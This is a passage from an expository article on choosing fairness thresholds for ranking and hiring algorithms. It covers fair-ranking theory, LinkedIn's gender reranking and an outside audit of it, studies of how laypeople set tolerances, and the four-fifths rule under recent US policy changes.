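| B, A, B | 0.12 |

Suppose a list has three people, one from group A and two from group B. The best order puts the person from A in the middle. The model can't produce that order because it has identical data on the two people from B and gives them the same score, so both rank above the person from A or both rank below. The next list may have two people from A and one from B, where it's fairer to put A first. Whichever group the model scores higher, it will get one of the two lists wrong. Nobody gains from the extra disparity, since all three people are equally qualified.

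Singh and colleagues generalize this into a theorem, which says that if fairness has any weight, there are populations for which no scoring rule achieves the best compromise. They assume the model already has everyone's true relevance and group, so more training data would not help.

Adding random noise to the scores, as Fair-PG-Rank in effect does, doesn't remove the problem. Some draws will still put the groups in the worse order, and a ranker that used the same draws but reversed the group order in those cases would do better. This part of the proof measures the size of the gap in each draw before averaging. It doesn't apply to an organization that limits only expected exposure, because a gap in favour of A in one draw can then cancel a gap in favour of B in another.

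When gaps can cancel across many lists, a numerical counterexample shows that using a scoring rule can lose more accuracy than optimizing the rankings directly. The example uses lists of eight items drawn from five types, with relevance from 1 to 5 and alternating groups, and covers every possible scoring rule. The most accurate ranking had a utility of 13.36 (measured by a version of DCG) and a disparity of 0.45. With no disparity, the best scoring rule reached 11.75, a loss of 12%, while optimizing the rankings directly reached 13.21, a loss of 1%.

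The scoring rules also left large gaps in the curve. As the weight on fairness increased, the best rule's disparity dropped from 0.45 to 0.33 and then directly to zero.

This contradicts one of Zhang and colleagues' arguments for penalties. They say that methods that build fairness into training are Pareto-efficient, meaning that fairness can't improve further without lowering ranking quality, and that reordering gives worse trade-offs. At most, the claim holds among rankings that a score can produce. SPOFR doesn't have this limitation because its optimizer arranges the whole list instead of sorting it by score.

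Singh and colleagues propose learning relevance alone and then building each list one place at a time. At each place, a greedy version compares the best remaining candidate from each group and picks the one that gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness so far. The best choice at one place can make the whole list worse, so they also use beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial lists at every step. On the small synthetic lists, where they could check every order, beam search came close to the true trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness.

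The results on real data depend on how well a model can predict relevance:

- On COMPAS, beam search kept most of its accuracy at strict settings, where the scoring model lost much of its own. The two converged when accuracy had most of the weight.
- On German credit data, the reordering methods did better than two scoring models.
- On film ratings, where a linear model explained only 9% of the variation, reordering did no better than scoring.

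The COMPAS comparison isn't quite even, because the reordering methods used an ensemble of decision trees to predict relevance, while the scoring model was linear. The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, but it doesn't give the size of the loss for a particular employer. In the simulations, the loss was largest when fairness had a high weight and the groups were similarly qualified, and it disappeared when one group was far more qualified than the other.

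Reordering requires applicants' group labels, so an employer that can't lawfully collect them may be left with the worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The experiments also cover only two groups at a time.

### LinkedIn's talent search

Benchmarks can't show whether users notice a loss of accuracy. The best-known evidence from a working system comes from LinkedIn's Talent Search, which recruiters use to look for candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn began to reorder the results by gender.

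The target is each gender's share of the candidates who match the recruiter's search. If women are 40% of the matches, the first 10 places should include four women and the first 20 should include eight. The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, rounded down to a whole person, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from that group. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum. The fairness threshold is therefore less than one person at every point in the list.

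Geyik and colleagues tested this for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the reordered results. They measured disparity with MinSkew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the worst-off group's share of the top places to its target share.

| Result | Original ranking | Reordered ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimums | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

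The first MinSkew value means the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, and the second means it had 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted each changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the reordering for all Recruiter users worldwide.

This is good evidence that a strict threshold on gender can do a business very little harm. It is limited evidence about accuracy, because messages are an early step in hiring and the test results don't include who got jobs. The choice of target also limited the harm, since LinkedIn compared the results with the people who matched each search, not the workforce as a whole. The deployment covered only gender, although the same framework could use combinations such as gender and age group.

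Simulations in the same paper suggest that minimums would be harder to meet for combinations of attributes. Geyik and colleagues generated a million ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy always meets its minimums with up to three groups. With four or more, two groups can need the same place at once, and violations became more common as the number of groups grew. Algorithms that plan further ahead had no violations in the simulations, but their NDCG was lower. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy, which was more accurate and always meets its minimums for an attribute with two values.

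LinkedIn said in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) that it would explore audits by vetted outside experts. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic et al., 2025) was the first independent audit of Talent Search. Working without LinkedIn's permission or help, the researchers paid for Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels 95% of the time.

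Behzad and colleagues found that women were under-represented in the first 25 places in nearly every search where they could see most of the candidate pool. The imbalance had mostly disappeared by about rank 100. Across 12 searches with almost complete data, MinSkew in the top 25, 50, 75 and 100 was significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported.

A benchmark of −0.011 is too strict for the first page, which has 25 places. If women are 30% of the pool, their exact share is 7.5 places. With seven women, MinSkew is −0.07, and with eight it is −0.03 because men are then slightly short, so even the best possible order misses the benchmark. Behzad and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the smallest unavoidable skew, but women's representation at the very top was still well below the benchmark.

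They infer from the shrinking imbalance that LinkedIn probably still corrects for gender in some way. That inference is weaker, because the share of women in any ranking approaches their share of the pool as you count more of the list. In one set of searches, six of the eight pools had fewer than 200 people, so the first 100 places covered more than half of each.

The audit weakens the argument that LinkedIn can make its rankings equal without a trade-off. Recruiters pay most attention to the first page, and if women are under-represented there, recruiters aren't seeing the equal rankings whose effects the 2018 test measured. But the audit doesn't show that LinkedIn's original results were wrong. The company may have changed its algorithm since 2019, Recruiter Lite shows only people within three connections of the account holder, and 12 searches are a small sample.

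Neither study shows how much accuracy a model would lose under a threshold for Black women. Behzad and colleagues analysed gender and race separately. Their automated labels for four racial categories matched human judgements only about two thirds of the time, so they compared non-Hispanic White candidates with everyone else combined.

### When the scores themselves are biased

All the losses in accuracy described so far depend on the recorded scores being right, because NDCG compares a ranking with those scores. If assessors scored some groups too low, a ranking that moves those groups up will lose NDCG even when it puts better people first. In that case, much of the apparent loss in accuracy from fairness is measurement error.

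Common benchmarks are open to this objection. Memarrast and colleagues note that researchers regard the reoffending labels in COMPAS as noisy. Singh and colleagues move further from actual reoffending by using the COMPAS prediction of violent reoffending as each defendant's "true relevance". Accuracy then means agreement with a risk score whose fairness is disputed, and a high rank means a high predicted risk, which does not benefit the defendant.

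The example of the eight candidates shows how much this can matter. Suppose assessors took the same number of points off everyone in groups C and D. The employer sees the same recorded scores in each case. The table gives the NDCG it would calculate if it knew the true scores.

| Points wrongly deducted from C and D | Sorted by recorded score | Most equal single ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
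| 4 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| 6 | 0.940 | 0.953 |

With no bias, equality lowers accuracy by 0.041. With a bias of four points the loss almost disappears, and with six points the more equal ordering is also the more accurate one. The employer would draw the same trade-off curve in all three cases because it has only the recorded scores to work from.

But nobody can assume that the scores are biased, or that the bias is the right size. If the recorded scores are accurate, the first row applies and the stricter threshold makes the ranking less accurate. The employer interviews weaker candidates, and the second candidate from group A, who has the second-highest score overall, drops from second place to last. Pastor and Bonchi's premise that no group is more skilled than another would settle whether the scores are biased only by assuming the answer.

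A second reply is that the scores are biased but a stricter ε is not the right remedy. In the six-point case, the corrected scores are 12 and 11 for group C and 10 and 9 for group D. Sorting by these scores would put C in the first two places and B in the last two. NDCG would return to 1 and the exposure gap to 0.49. Correcting the scores and equalizing exposure are different aims. An organization that knows how large the bias is should correct it, as CIFRank tries to do, and then decide separately how much disparity to accept.

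Both replies are sound, but the usual curve still isn't a neutral measure of how much accuracy a stricter threshold loses. Organizations rarely know the size of the bias, and later evidence such as job performance is available only for the people they hired. LinkedIn's test partly avoided the problem by measuring what recruiters and candidates did, although recruiters can share the prejudices of whoever produced the labels. An employer can at least redraw its curve under several assumptions about bias, as in the table. If a threshold's loss of accuracy looks acceptable only when the assumed bias is six points, whoever chooses that threshold should also have to justify that assumption.

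## Thresholds chosen by experts, users and affected people

A trade-off curve shows how much ranking quality is lost at each fairness threshold, but someone still has to choose the threshold. At large technology companies, the engineers who build the model usually make this choice, and they may never express it as a number.

### Engineers and product teams

In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 machine-learning engineers and researchers at seven companies that each serve more than a billion customers a year (*Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, 2025). All 11 worked on recommender systems, which rank things such as videos, products or job advertisements for each user.

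The published findings include no numerical limit on disparity. The engineers start from a hunch about where a model may be biased, write a measure to check it, and revise the measure once they have data from real users. They typically write more than five new measures per project. One engineer contrasted the legal team's clear rules with "fairness guidelines, which we don't really have". Another knew of no convincing standard procedure for deciding between groups of users whose interests conflict.

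The company's fairness team usually got involved only after the model had gone into online testing, and most of the engineers could decide whether to follow its advice. They would normally remove a single feature if the team asked, but a request that meant a lot of work would need further discussion. None of them spent more than a tenth of their time on fairness.

In effect, the engineers accept whatever disparity remains when they move on to other work. This is especially risky for small intersectional groups. One engineer had thousands of groups to consider and called uniformity across all of them "nearly impossible", and another said most of the training data were too sparse to enforce fairness between groups.

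The sample is small, and people who volunteer for such interviews probably care about fairness more than most. Yan and colleagues also didn't interview the legal or fairness teams, who may have targets that the engineers didn't mention. LinkedIn's rule for Talent Search, which keeps each gender within one person of its share, shows that a product team can set a precise threshold, but LinkedIn chose that rule without asking the candidates it ranks.

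### Twenty-six people set their own limits

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked people who might be affected by a model's decisions, rather than experts, to choose the fairness criteria. They recruited 30 people with no training in AI development and analysed the answers of 26. Each spent almost two hours with a researcher and a prototype tool, examining a model that rated 200 loan applicants from the German credit data as good or bad risks. The participants chose which attributes to check for unfairness, picked or invented a measure for each, and set the maximum unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%.

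Participants chose attributes well beyond those that the law protects. They chose six each on average, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 participants each, followed by age with 20. Fifteen chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, which one participant called "nonsense" as a basis for a credit decision.

Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different attributes. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's rating stay the same if only the attribute in question changed. Nobody chose demographic parity, also called statistical parity, even though most fair ranking methods that reorder a ranking are based on it.

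The tolerances for the most common pairings were low:

| Attribute | Measure | People who chose this pairing | Average tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.0% |
| Telephone | Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Number of dependents | Equal approval rates among people who are alike in another respect, such as savings | 3 | 3.5% |
| Foreign worker | Equalized odds (equal approval rates among good risks, and also among bad risks) | 5 | 3.2% |

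Luo and colleagues compare these figures with a gap of about 10%, which many developers accept, and with the 20% that the four-fifths rule allows. They conclude that people without AI expertise set stricter thresholds than experts do.

That conclusion needs qualifying because each average rests on three to six answers, and the pairings leave out some of the most tolerant participants. One person accepted 40% for foreign workers and another accepted 20%, but neither answer counts towards the 3.2% because both people had chosen a different measure. Tolerances also varied widely for the measures that participants created themselves, usually by combining existing ones. The averages for these measures ranged from 0.5% (two people, who answered 0% and 1%) to 40% (one person).

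The comparison with the four-fifths rule also mixes two scales. The rule limits a ratio, while a tolerance of 3.2% for equalized odds limits a difference in percentage points. The model in the study approved 170 of the 200 applicants, or 85%. At that rate, an impact ratio of 0.8 means a gap of 17 points, so a limit of 3.2 points is far stricter. But if an employer interviews 10% of one group, a gap of 3.2 points would let it interview only 6.8% of another, an impact ratio of 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule. A tolerance that people give for loans therefore can't simply be applied to a shortlist.

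Participants had no loan at stake and didn't have to give up any accuracy for a lower limit, so they could be strict without losing anything. The researcher also asked for the maximum "unfairness" they would accept, and few people want to accept much unfairness. Asking about a "difference in approval rates" might have produced higher numbers. Some participants wanted perfect fairness at first, then allowed some leeway once they thought about what was feasible, so they might well have allowed more if they had seen what a strict limit would sacrifice.

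When a group is small, a single decision can also determine whether a model meets a limit this low. Among applicants who had been in their jobs for more than four years, the model approved 74 of 81 men and 14 of 15 women, a gap of 2 points. If it had rejected one more woman, the gap would have been 4.7 points, and the model would have failed a limit of 3.5%.

The study covers one scenario, and its model sorts people into two classes rather than ranking them. Participants stated a tolerance for each attribute separately, not for combinations such as young women who are foreign workers. Because disparities in single attributes can compound, someone who accepts 5% for gender and 5% for foreign workers may unintentionally be accepting about 10% for women who are foreign workers.

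The analysis leaves out four of the 30 people because they wanted the model to judge everyone by their ability to repay and to ignore gender and similar traits, whatever the resulting gap. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how people set limits on outcomes. In a real consultation, though, they would be 13% of the participants, and they would answer that there should be no such limit.

### How people judge rankings

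In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 people online to rate how fairly a fictional school district had ranked eight students for scholarships. First place was worth $8,000 and last place $1,000. Participants saw each student's grade and group, with the groups labelled either Black and White or purple and yellow.

The researchers built the rankings to score well or badly on two measures. Attribute rank parity (ARP), the pairwise measure from MANI-Rank, gives every part of the list equal weight. NDKL compares each group's share of the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on with its share of the whole list, and gives more weight to the top.

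People strongly preferred rankings that followed the grades, even when those rankings scored as completely unfair on both measures. Some objected in their comments to any departure from grades. Others accepted that a student's background could justify an adjustment but wanted the district to be open about it. The racial labels affected the ratings when one group was larger than the other.

There was also some preference for NDKL over ARP, but this may partly reflect the preference for grades again. With four students in each group, the rankings that suited NDKL put three or six pairs of students out of grade order, compared with seven or eight for those that suited ARP.

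A second experiment, published in 2025, removed the grades and looked for the smallest difference in a fairness measure that people can reliably see. In *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings*, Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues showed 224 people pairs of rankings side by side, with each candidate as a yellow or purple mark, and asked which ranking was fairer. Each participant judged 194 pairs, for a total of about 43,000 judgments. The paper's total of 173,824 counts every participant in all four versions of the test, although each person took only one.

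This time, people noticed smaller changes in ARP than in NDKL. Their judgements were more consistent for lists of 100 candidates than for lists of 20. Many looked for clusters of one colour or for an even pattern, which suits a measure like ARP that gives every part of the list equal weight.

An applicant who misses an interview because of a small disparity loses just as much whether or not an onlooker would notice the pattern. The smallest visible difference is therefore a weak basis for a fairness threshold, even if nobody will object to a disparity they can't see. It is more useful as a warning about checking shortlists by eye, since a manager who glances at a list of 20 may miss a disparity that a calculation would find.

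In *It's the most fair thing to do*, a study of hiring, Sarkar and Liem (2024) found that people understood many of the mathematical definitions of fairness well, but rated them differently for fairness, practicality and potential to increase diversity. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) turned the principles behind common fairness measures into statements that people could agree or disagree with, then used an example dataset to show that the measures people favour can conflict.

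These findings are more consistent than they first appear. The loan participants tolerated little difference in how similar people were treated, while the scholarship participants accepted unequal outcomes that followed from grades. This suggests that many people would set a low ε for applicants with equal qualifications and a much higher one, or none, for groups as a whole. Whether that is defensible depends on whether the grades measure merit fairly, which participants in the scholarship experiment had to guess.

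Few tools let people directly limit the disparity in a ranking. One exception is the system in *Help or Hinder?* (2023), in which participants combined several teachers' rankings of students into one for awarding scholarships. One version had a slider that controlled ARP, so users could set the disparity they accepted and see the resulting ranking. This is closer to a real choice of threshold than giving a percentage on a questionnaire, because users see which students move up or down.

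### Giving each party a weight

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, propose that interested parties negotiate over weights instead of limits. Their framework has eight measures, each a ratio between a disadvantaged and an advantaged group, where 1 means parity. The eight come from three yes-or-no choices:

- compare matched individuals, or compare whole groups
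- accept existing differences between groups as legitimate ("infra-marginal"), or treat them as the result of systemic inequality ("intersectional")
- count everyone, or only people whose true outcome was positive

The parties agree on a weight w for each measure R, and training then minimizes:

prediction loss − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

"Intersectional" here describes a view about where disparities come from, not the groups the model compares. In every experiment, the protected attribute had only two values, such as White and non-White, so none of the results concern Black women specifically.

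The main case study uses the COMPAS data on reoffending. Rahman and colleagues imagine public safety advocates who want equal treatment for people with similar records, and civil rights organizations that want equal outcomes for Black and White defendants. No such advocates or organizations took part, so the researchers inferred their preferences from published literature and assigned one measure to each party.

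When each party chose alone, the public safety measure reached 0.83 with an accuracy of 94.3%, and the civil rights measure reached 0.95 with an accuracy of 96.1%. The table shows the results when they shared the weights, with λ fixed at 3.

| Weights (public safety / civil rights) | Public safety measure | Civil rights measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
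| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

The middle row is the balanced "consensus" solution. It gives the public safety advocates an equal share of the weight but leaves them about where they would have been without any fairness term. Without that term, the four measures of the public safety type were between 0.70 and 0.73, and accuracy was 96.6%. If each party had demanded a ratio of at least 0.8, all three mixtures would have failed, and the parties would have discovered this only after training, as with any penalty weight.

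The compromise worked better on the MEPS health-care data. Equal weights gave 0.81 for the measure assigned to health-care providers and 0.93 for the one assigned to public health officials, while accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

The COMPAS accuracy figures call for some caution because 96.6% is surprisingly high for predicting who will reoffend, and the inputs may have included information that revealed the outcome. When a party chose alone, it could only pick settings that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the original model's. This limit is also an important threshold, and the researchers set it without giving any of the parties a say.

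Despite these problems, the framework helps the parties find out which of their goals can be met together. They could look at the table, agree on minimum ratios, and then search for weights that achieve them.

### Combining five answers

Suppose an organization does ask people for limits, and they disagree. The five participants in the loan study who chose equalized odds for foreign workers gave tolerances of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 5%. Common ways of combining them give four different thresholds:

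| Rule | Threshold | People who wanted a stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer wins | 1% | 0 |
| Median | 3% | 2 |
| Average | 3.2% | 3 |
| Most common answer | 5% | 3 |

A model with a gap of 4% would pass under the last rule and fail under the others. Luo and colleagues suggest using the most common answer as one simple option, but here it would set a limit that three of the five people consider too loose.

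The average uses everyone's answer, so one person can shift it a long way. If one of the two people who said 5% claimed to accept 100%, the average would jump from 3.2% to 22.2%, while the median would stay at 3%. Adding one sincere answer of 40% to the original answers would raise the average to 9.3% but the median only to 4%.

A vote can produce either 3% or 5%, depending on its form. If everyone votes once for their own figure, 5% wins with two votes. If the group instead compares two limits at a time, and each person votes for the one closer to their own figure, 3% beats every alternative, including 5% by three votes to two. With an odd number of voters, this second method always selects the median, so the median is the best default for a group that has already agreed on what to measure.

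Setting the limit at the strictest answer protects the most worried participants, but the limit can fall and never rise as more people take part. Several of the 26 participants answered 0% for at least one attribute. In a consultation of hundreds, somebody almost certainly would, and an organization that limits exposure would then have to use a lottery or ignore the result.

All these rules assume that the answers concern the same measure, but mostly they don't. Of the 21 people who wanted to check foreign-worker status, only five chose equalized odds, the most popular measure for that attribute. If an organization adopted that measure and took the median tolerance, it would be relying on fewer than a quarter of those 21 people. It could ask everyone again after choosing the measure, but many would then be setting a limit on something they hadn't wanted to measure.

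Deliberation handles this better than arithmetic because people can discuss the measure and the number together. The same research group earlier proposed *EARN Fairness* (2024), in which people without AI expertise learn about fairness measures, state their preferences and negotiate a joint choice. People's views change as they learn more. In the loan study, 10 of the 26 participants revised their priorities during a single session, mostly in small ways and without anyone arguing with them.

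But negotiation is slow, doesn't scale well to large numbers of people, and can end in deadlock. Whoever decides what applies during a deadlock also influences the threshold. If the company keeps its current model until the group agrees, the people who said 5% can simply wait, whereas the person who said 1% can wait if the strictest proposal applies in the meantime.

### Who has standing to decide

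Luo and colleagues argue that affected people should decide on an equal footing with experts. One reason is that affected people bear the consequences. When a company accepts a large disparity, it saves itself trouble and may gain accuracy, but the applicants it wrongly passes over are harmed. Affected people also notice things that experts overlook, as the objection to the telephone attribute suggests. *EARN Fairness* also warns that when experts alone choose the measures, a model can be technically fair and still be rejected in practice.

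Experts can reply that the consequences of a threshold are hard to see without training. A limit of 3.2 percentage points sounds strict but can permit an impact ratio of 0.68, and one decision may determine whether a group of 15 meets a limit. Nine of the 26 loan participants said that understanding the measures took considerable time and effort. People may also make several demands that no model can meet at once.

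This is a good argument for involving experts, but it doesn't show that they should choose the threshold. An engineer can tell applicants how much accuracy falls and how many people change position when ε is lowered from 0.2 to 0.1. Whether the change is worth it depends on what the applicants owe one another, and an engineer has no special knowledge of that. The interviews at technology companies don't suggest that engineers want to make this choice either, since several asked for clearer guidance.

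Who counts as "affected people" is also unclear. The group includes those whom a stricter limit would move down the ranking. It may also include future customers or patients, who are not ranked but have an interest in who gets hired. An employer can largely determine the chosen limit by consulting only the people who would gain from a strict one, or only those who would lose.

An elected body avoids some of these problems because it answers to all of these people, can bind companies that would rather not consult anyone, and can stop them from searching for a lenient panel. But its decisions are likely to be coarse, because a legislature can't set a separate limit for every occupation, measure and length of shortlist. It would be sensible for elected bodies to set the loosest limit allowed and for affected people to choose stricter limits for particular uses, with experts showing both groups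 what each option would do.

### Outvoted on their own protection

Small groups can still have little influence on a threshold chosen through a consultation or an election. In the earlier example, 12 of 1,000 applicants belong to one intersectional group. Suppose those 12 would accept a disparity of 5% and everyone else would accept 20%. The median is then 20% and the average is 19.8%, so the 12 have almost no effect on the rule meant to protect them, even if nobody in the majority wishes them harm.

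The group's 12 applicants may not be consulted at all. If the employer drew a panel of 26 applicants at random, the chance that it would include none of the 12 would be about 73%. The employer could reserve one seat for each of the 72 intersectional groups, but each group would then have only 1.4% of the votes, hardly more than the 1.2% this group has already.

Another option is to let each group set the limit on its own disadvantage. The group of 12 could then demand an impact ratio of at least 0.95. But one interview changes their ratio by 0.2, so in practice they would be demanding full equality with the most-selected group. Every other group could do the same, and any places one group gained would have to come from another, quite possibly another group of 12. Someone would also have to decide which groups may set a limit, which again raises the question of how finely to divide people.

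A veto for the strictest group has similar drawbacks, and weighting a group's votes by its past disadvantage requires a majority to agree on the weights. Small groups need a minimum level of protection that the other applicants can't vote away. The engineers, panels or customers who choose thresholds could then set stricter ones than this minimum, but not looser ones. A company that adopts such a minimum voluntarily can also drop it, so a lasting minimum has to come from someone with authority over the company.

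## Thresholds set by law, regulators and standards

The best-known minimum of this kind in the United States is the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments, and the Civil Service Commission adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The federal government is now withdrawing the guidelines, but the statute behind them, Title VII, remains in force.

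### What a ratio below 0.8 triggers

The 80% threshold is older than the guidelines. In 1971, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a committee of 32 professionals to advise it on employment tests. Daniel Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* describes the committee's choice of 80% as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. The committee also needed a check that enforcement staff could do without statistical training.

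Falling below 0.8 doesn't make an employer liable. Under the guidelines, the employer must then change the selection procedure or validate it, which means producing evidence that it predicts or measures performance in the job. Lawsuits follow a similar sequence, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
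3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The statute sets no number for the first step. The guidelines also let agencies find adverse impact when the ratio is 0.8 or higher, if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and find none when a lower ratio rests on a few people. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that the 0.8 standard had given courts no more than "a rule of thumb". Many courts instead ask whether the gap exceeds two or three standard deviations.

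### Black women under the four-fifths rule

In questions and answers published in March 1979, the federal agencies said that employers should compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but did not have to compare intersectional groups such as White men and Black women. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. They added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could still suggest discrimination.

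That reasoning fails in the earlier example of 400 applicants, where the impact ratio is 0.80 for gender, 0.80 for race and 0.64 between Black women and White men. The gaps between women and men and between Black and White applicants are each 1.8 standard errors, below the usual significance cutoff of 1.96, but the gap between Black women and White men is 2.6. An employer that followed the agencies' advice would therefore have found no disparity by either test, although the one comparison it could skip shows a clear one.

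Courts have been more willing than the agencies to combine attributes, and few would now follow *DeGraffenreid*. In *Frappied v. Affinity Blackhawk Gaming* (2020), the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit allowed women over 40 to sue a casino over the combined effect of sex and age, including for disparate impact. But the court did not set a threshold for such groups.

### The federal withdrawal

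In February 2026, EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional as the EEOC applied it. The department's legal advisers replied on 9 June that it was not. The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that the guidelines hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push them to make decisions by race. It didn't declare Title VII itself unconstitutional. Instead, it interpreted the statute narrowly:

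- A practice needs only to be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related.
- The applicant must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The alternative that the applicant proposes must serve the employer's purpose equally well, including in cost.

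In the opinion, the Office criticized the consequences of a low ratio, above all the validation studies, but didn't discuss the figure of 0.8 itself. It counted 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with job performance, and at least 19 for the other kinds. It also condemned separate EEOC guidelines from 1979 that encouraged voluntary affirmative action.

Agencies have since been removing the guidelines from their rules. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted references to them from its hiring rules in July. The Labor Department's office for federal contractors (OFCCP) repealed its copy, effective 26 October, as part of its *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*.

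The EEOC's copy of the guidelines matters most because the EEOC enforces Title VII against private employers. The White House's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, shows that the EEOC and the Justice Department submitted rescissions of the guidelines on 16 October, and that both were still pending later that month. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to publish its final rule in November, effective January 2027, but cautions that such dates often slip. The EEOC's four-fifths rule formally stands until a final rule takes effect.

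The EEOC also plans to end employers' duty to keep records of applicants' race and sex, but through a separate proposal that must first go through public comment. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that on 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory review office extended its approval of this record-keeping to June 2029.

Federal data on workforces may disappear sooner. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, reported that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports that employers with 100 or more workers have filed since 1966. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their workforces. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, said the change would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The reports count employees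 but not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them. They do count women and men separately within each racial group, so the EEOC can see where Black women are missing.

### Arguments over the opinion

The government's main argument is that the EEOC's interpretation gives employers an incentive to discriminate. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit if it used the results. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, announcing the opinion for the Justice Department, said the EEOC's interpretation fosters the discrimination it was meant to address.

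This concern is more serious with intersectional groups. The Office of Legal Counsel observes that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. With 72 small groups, at least one ratio will almost always fall below 0.8 by chance. If each such ratio triggered a costly validation study, employers would have a strong reason to adjust the results by race and sex until every group passed. This problem is a better reason to require statistical evidence for small groups, which the guidelines already allow for, than to stop measuring impact.

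The opinion's reading of business necessity is harder to defend. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court rejected a high-school diploma requirement and a general intelligence test because neither was significantly related to job performance. But the opinion lists high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests as presumptively job-related. Congress also stated in 1991 that it was restoring the *Griggs* meaning of business necessity. The Office replies that Duke Power presented a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. However, the Office acknowledges that the Court decided the case on a finding of no discriminatory intent.

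The Supreme Court has warned several times that disparate-impact liability without limits could be unconstitutional. It has not held that the EEOC's version is unconstitutional, and in *Ricci* it expressly left the question open. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the statute. In its view, rescission would remove the accepted method of defending a selection procedure but leave the liability. Employers would also have no official threshold.

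The narrow reading still implies a kind of threshold. If an employer must adopt an alternative only when it is equally effective, the law permits whatever disparity remains after every reduction that can be made without making selection less effective. In the earlier example of eight candidates, lowering the exposure gap from 0.49 to 0.4 reduced NDCG from 1.000 to 0.993, and an employer could cite even that loss as a reason to refuse. It could not give that reason where its model is inefficient, as in the example from Singh and colleagues in which a different order reduced disparity among three equally qualified people.

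The opinion expressly leaves aside disparate-impact claims under the separate federal law on age discrimination. Under that law, an employer can defend a disparate impact by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity as courts have usually understood it. The opinion would make the standard for race and sex more lenient too, but a test that disadvantages older Black women would still fall under two laws with different rules, and the opinion doesn't say which would apply to the combination.

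### Whether training towards a target is itself discrimination

According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. A developer who adds a penalty for racial disparity to a training loss has that purpose. On this view, the usual methods of fair ranking are unlawful in hiring, whatever threshold is chosen. The same argument applies to penalties for disparity between women and men, because Title VII also prohibits sex discrimination.

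Part of the question has a clearer answer. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. Whether a ranking model's score is such a test remains open, but a tool that orders applicants by predicted performance looks much like one. The legal risk therefore depends on where a method uses group labels:

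| Use of group labels | Example | Main legal difficulty in US hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Only to measure disparity | Impact ratios in an audit | Little, unless the employer then acts on race or sex |
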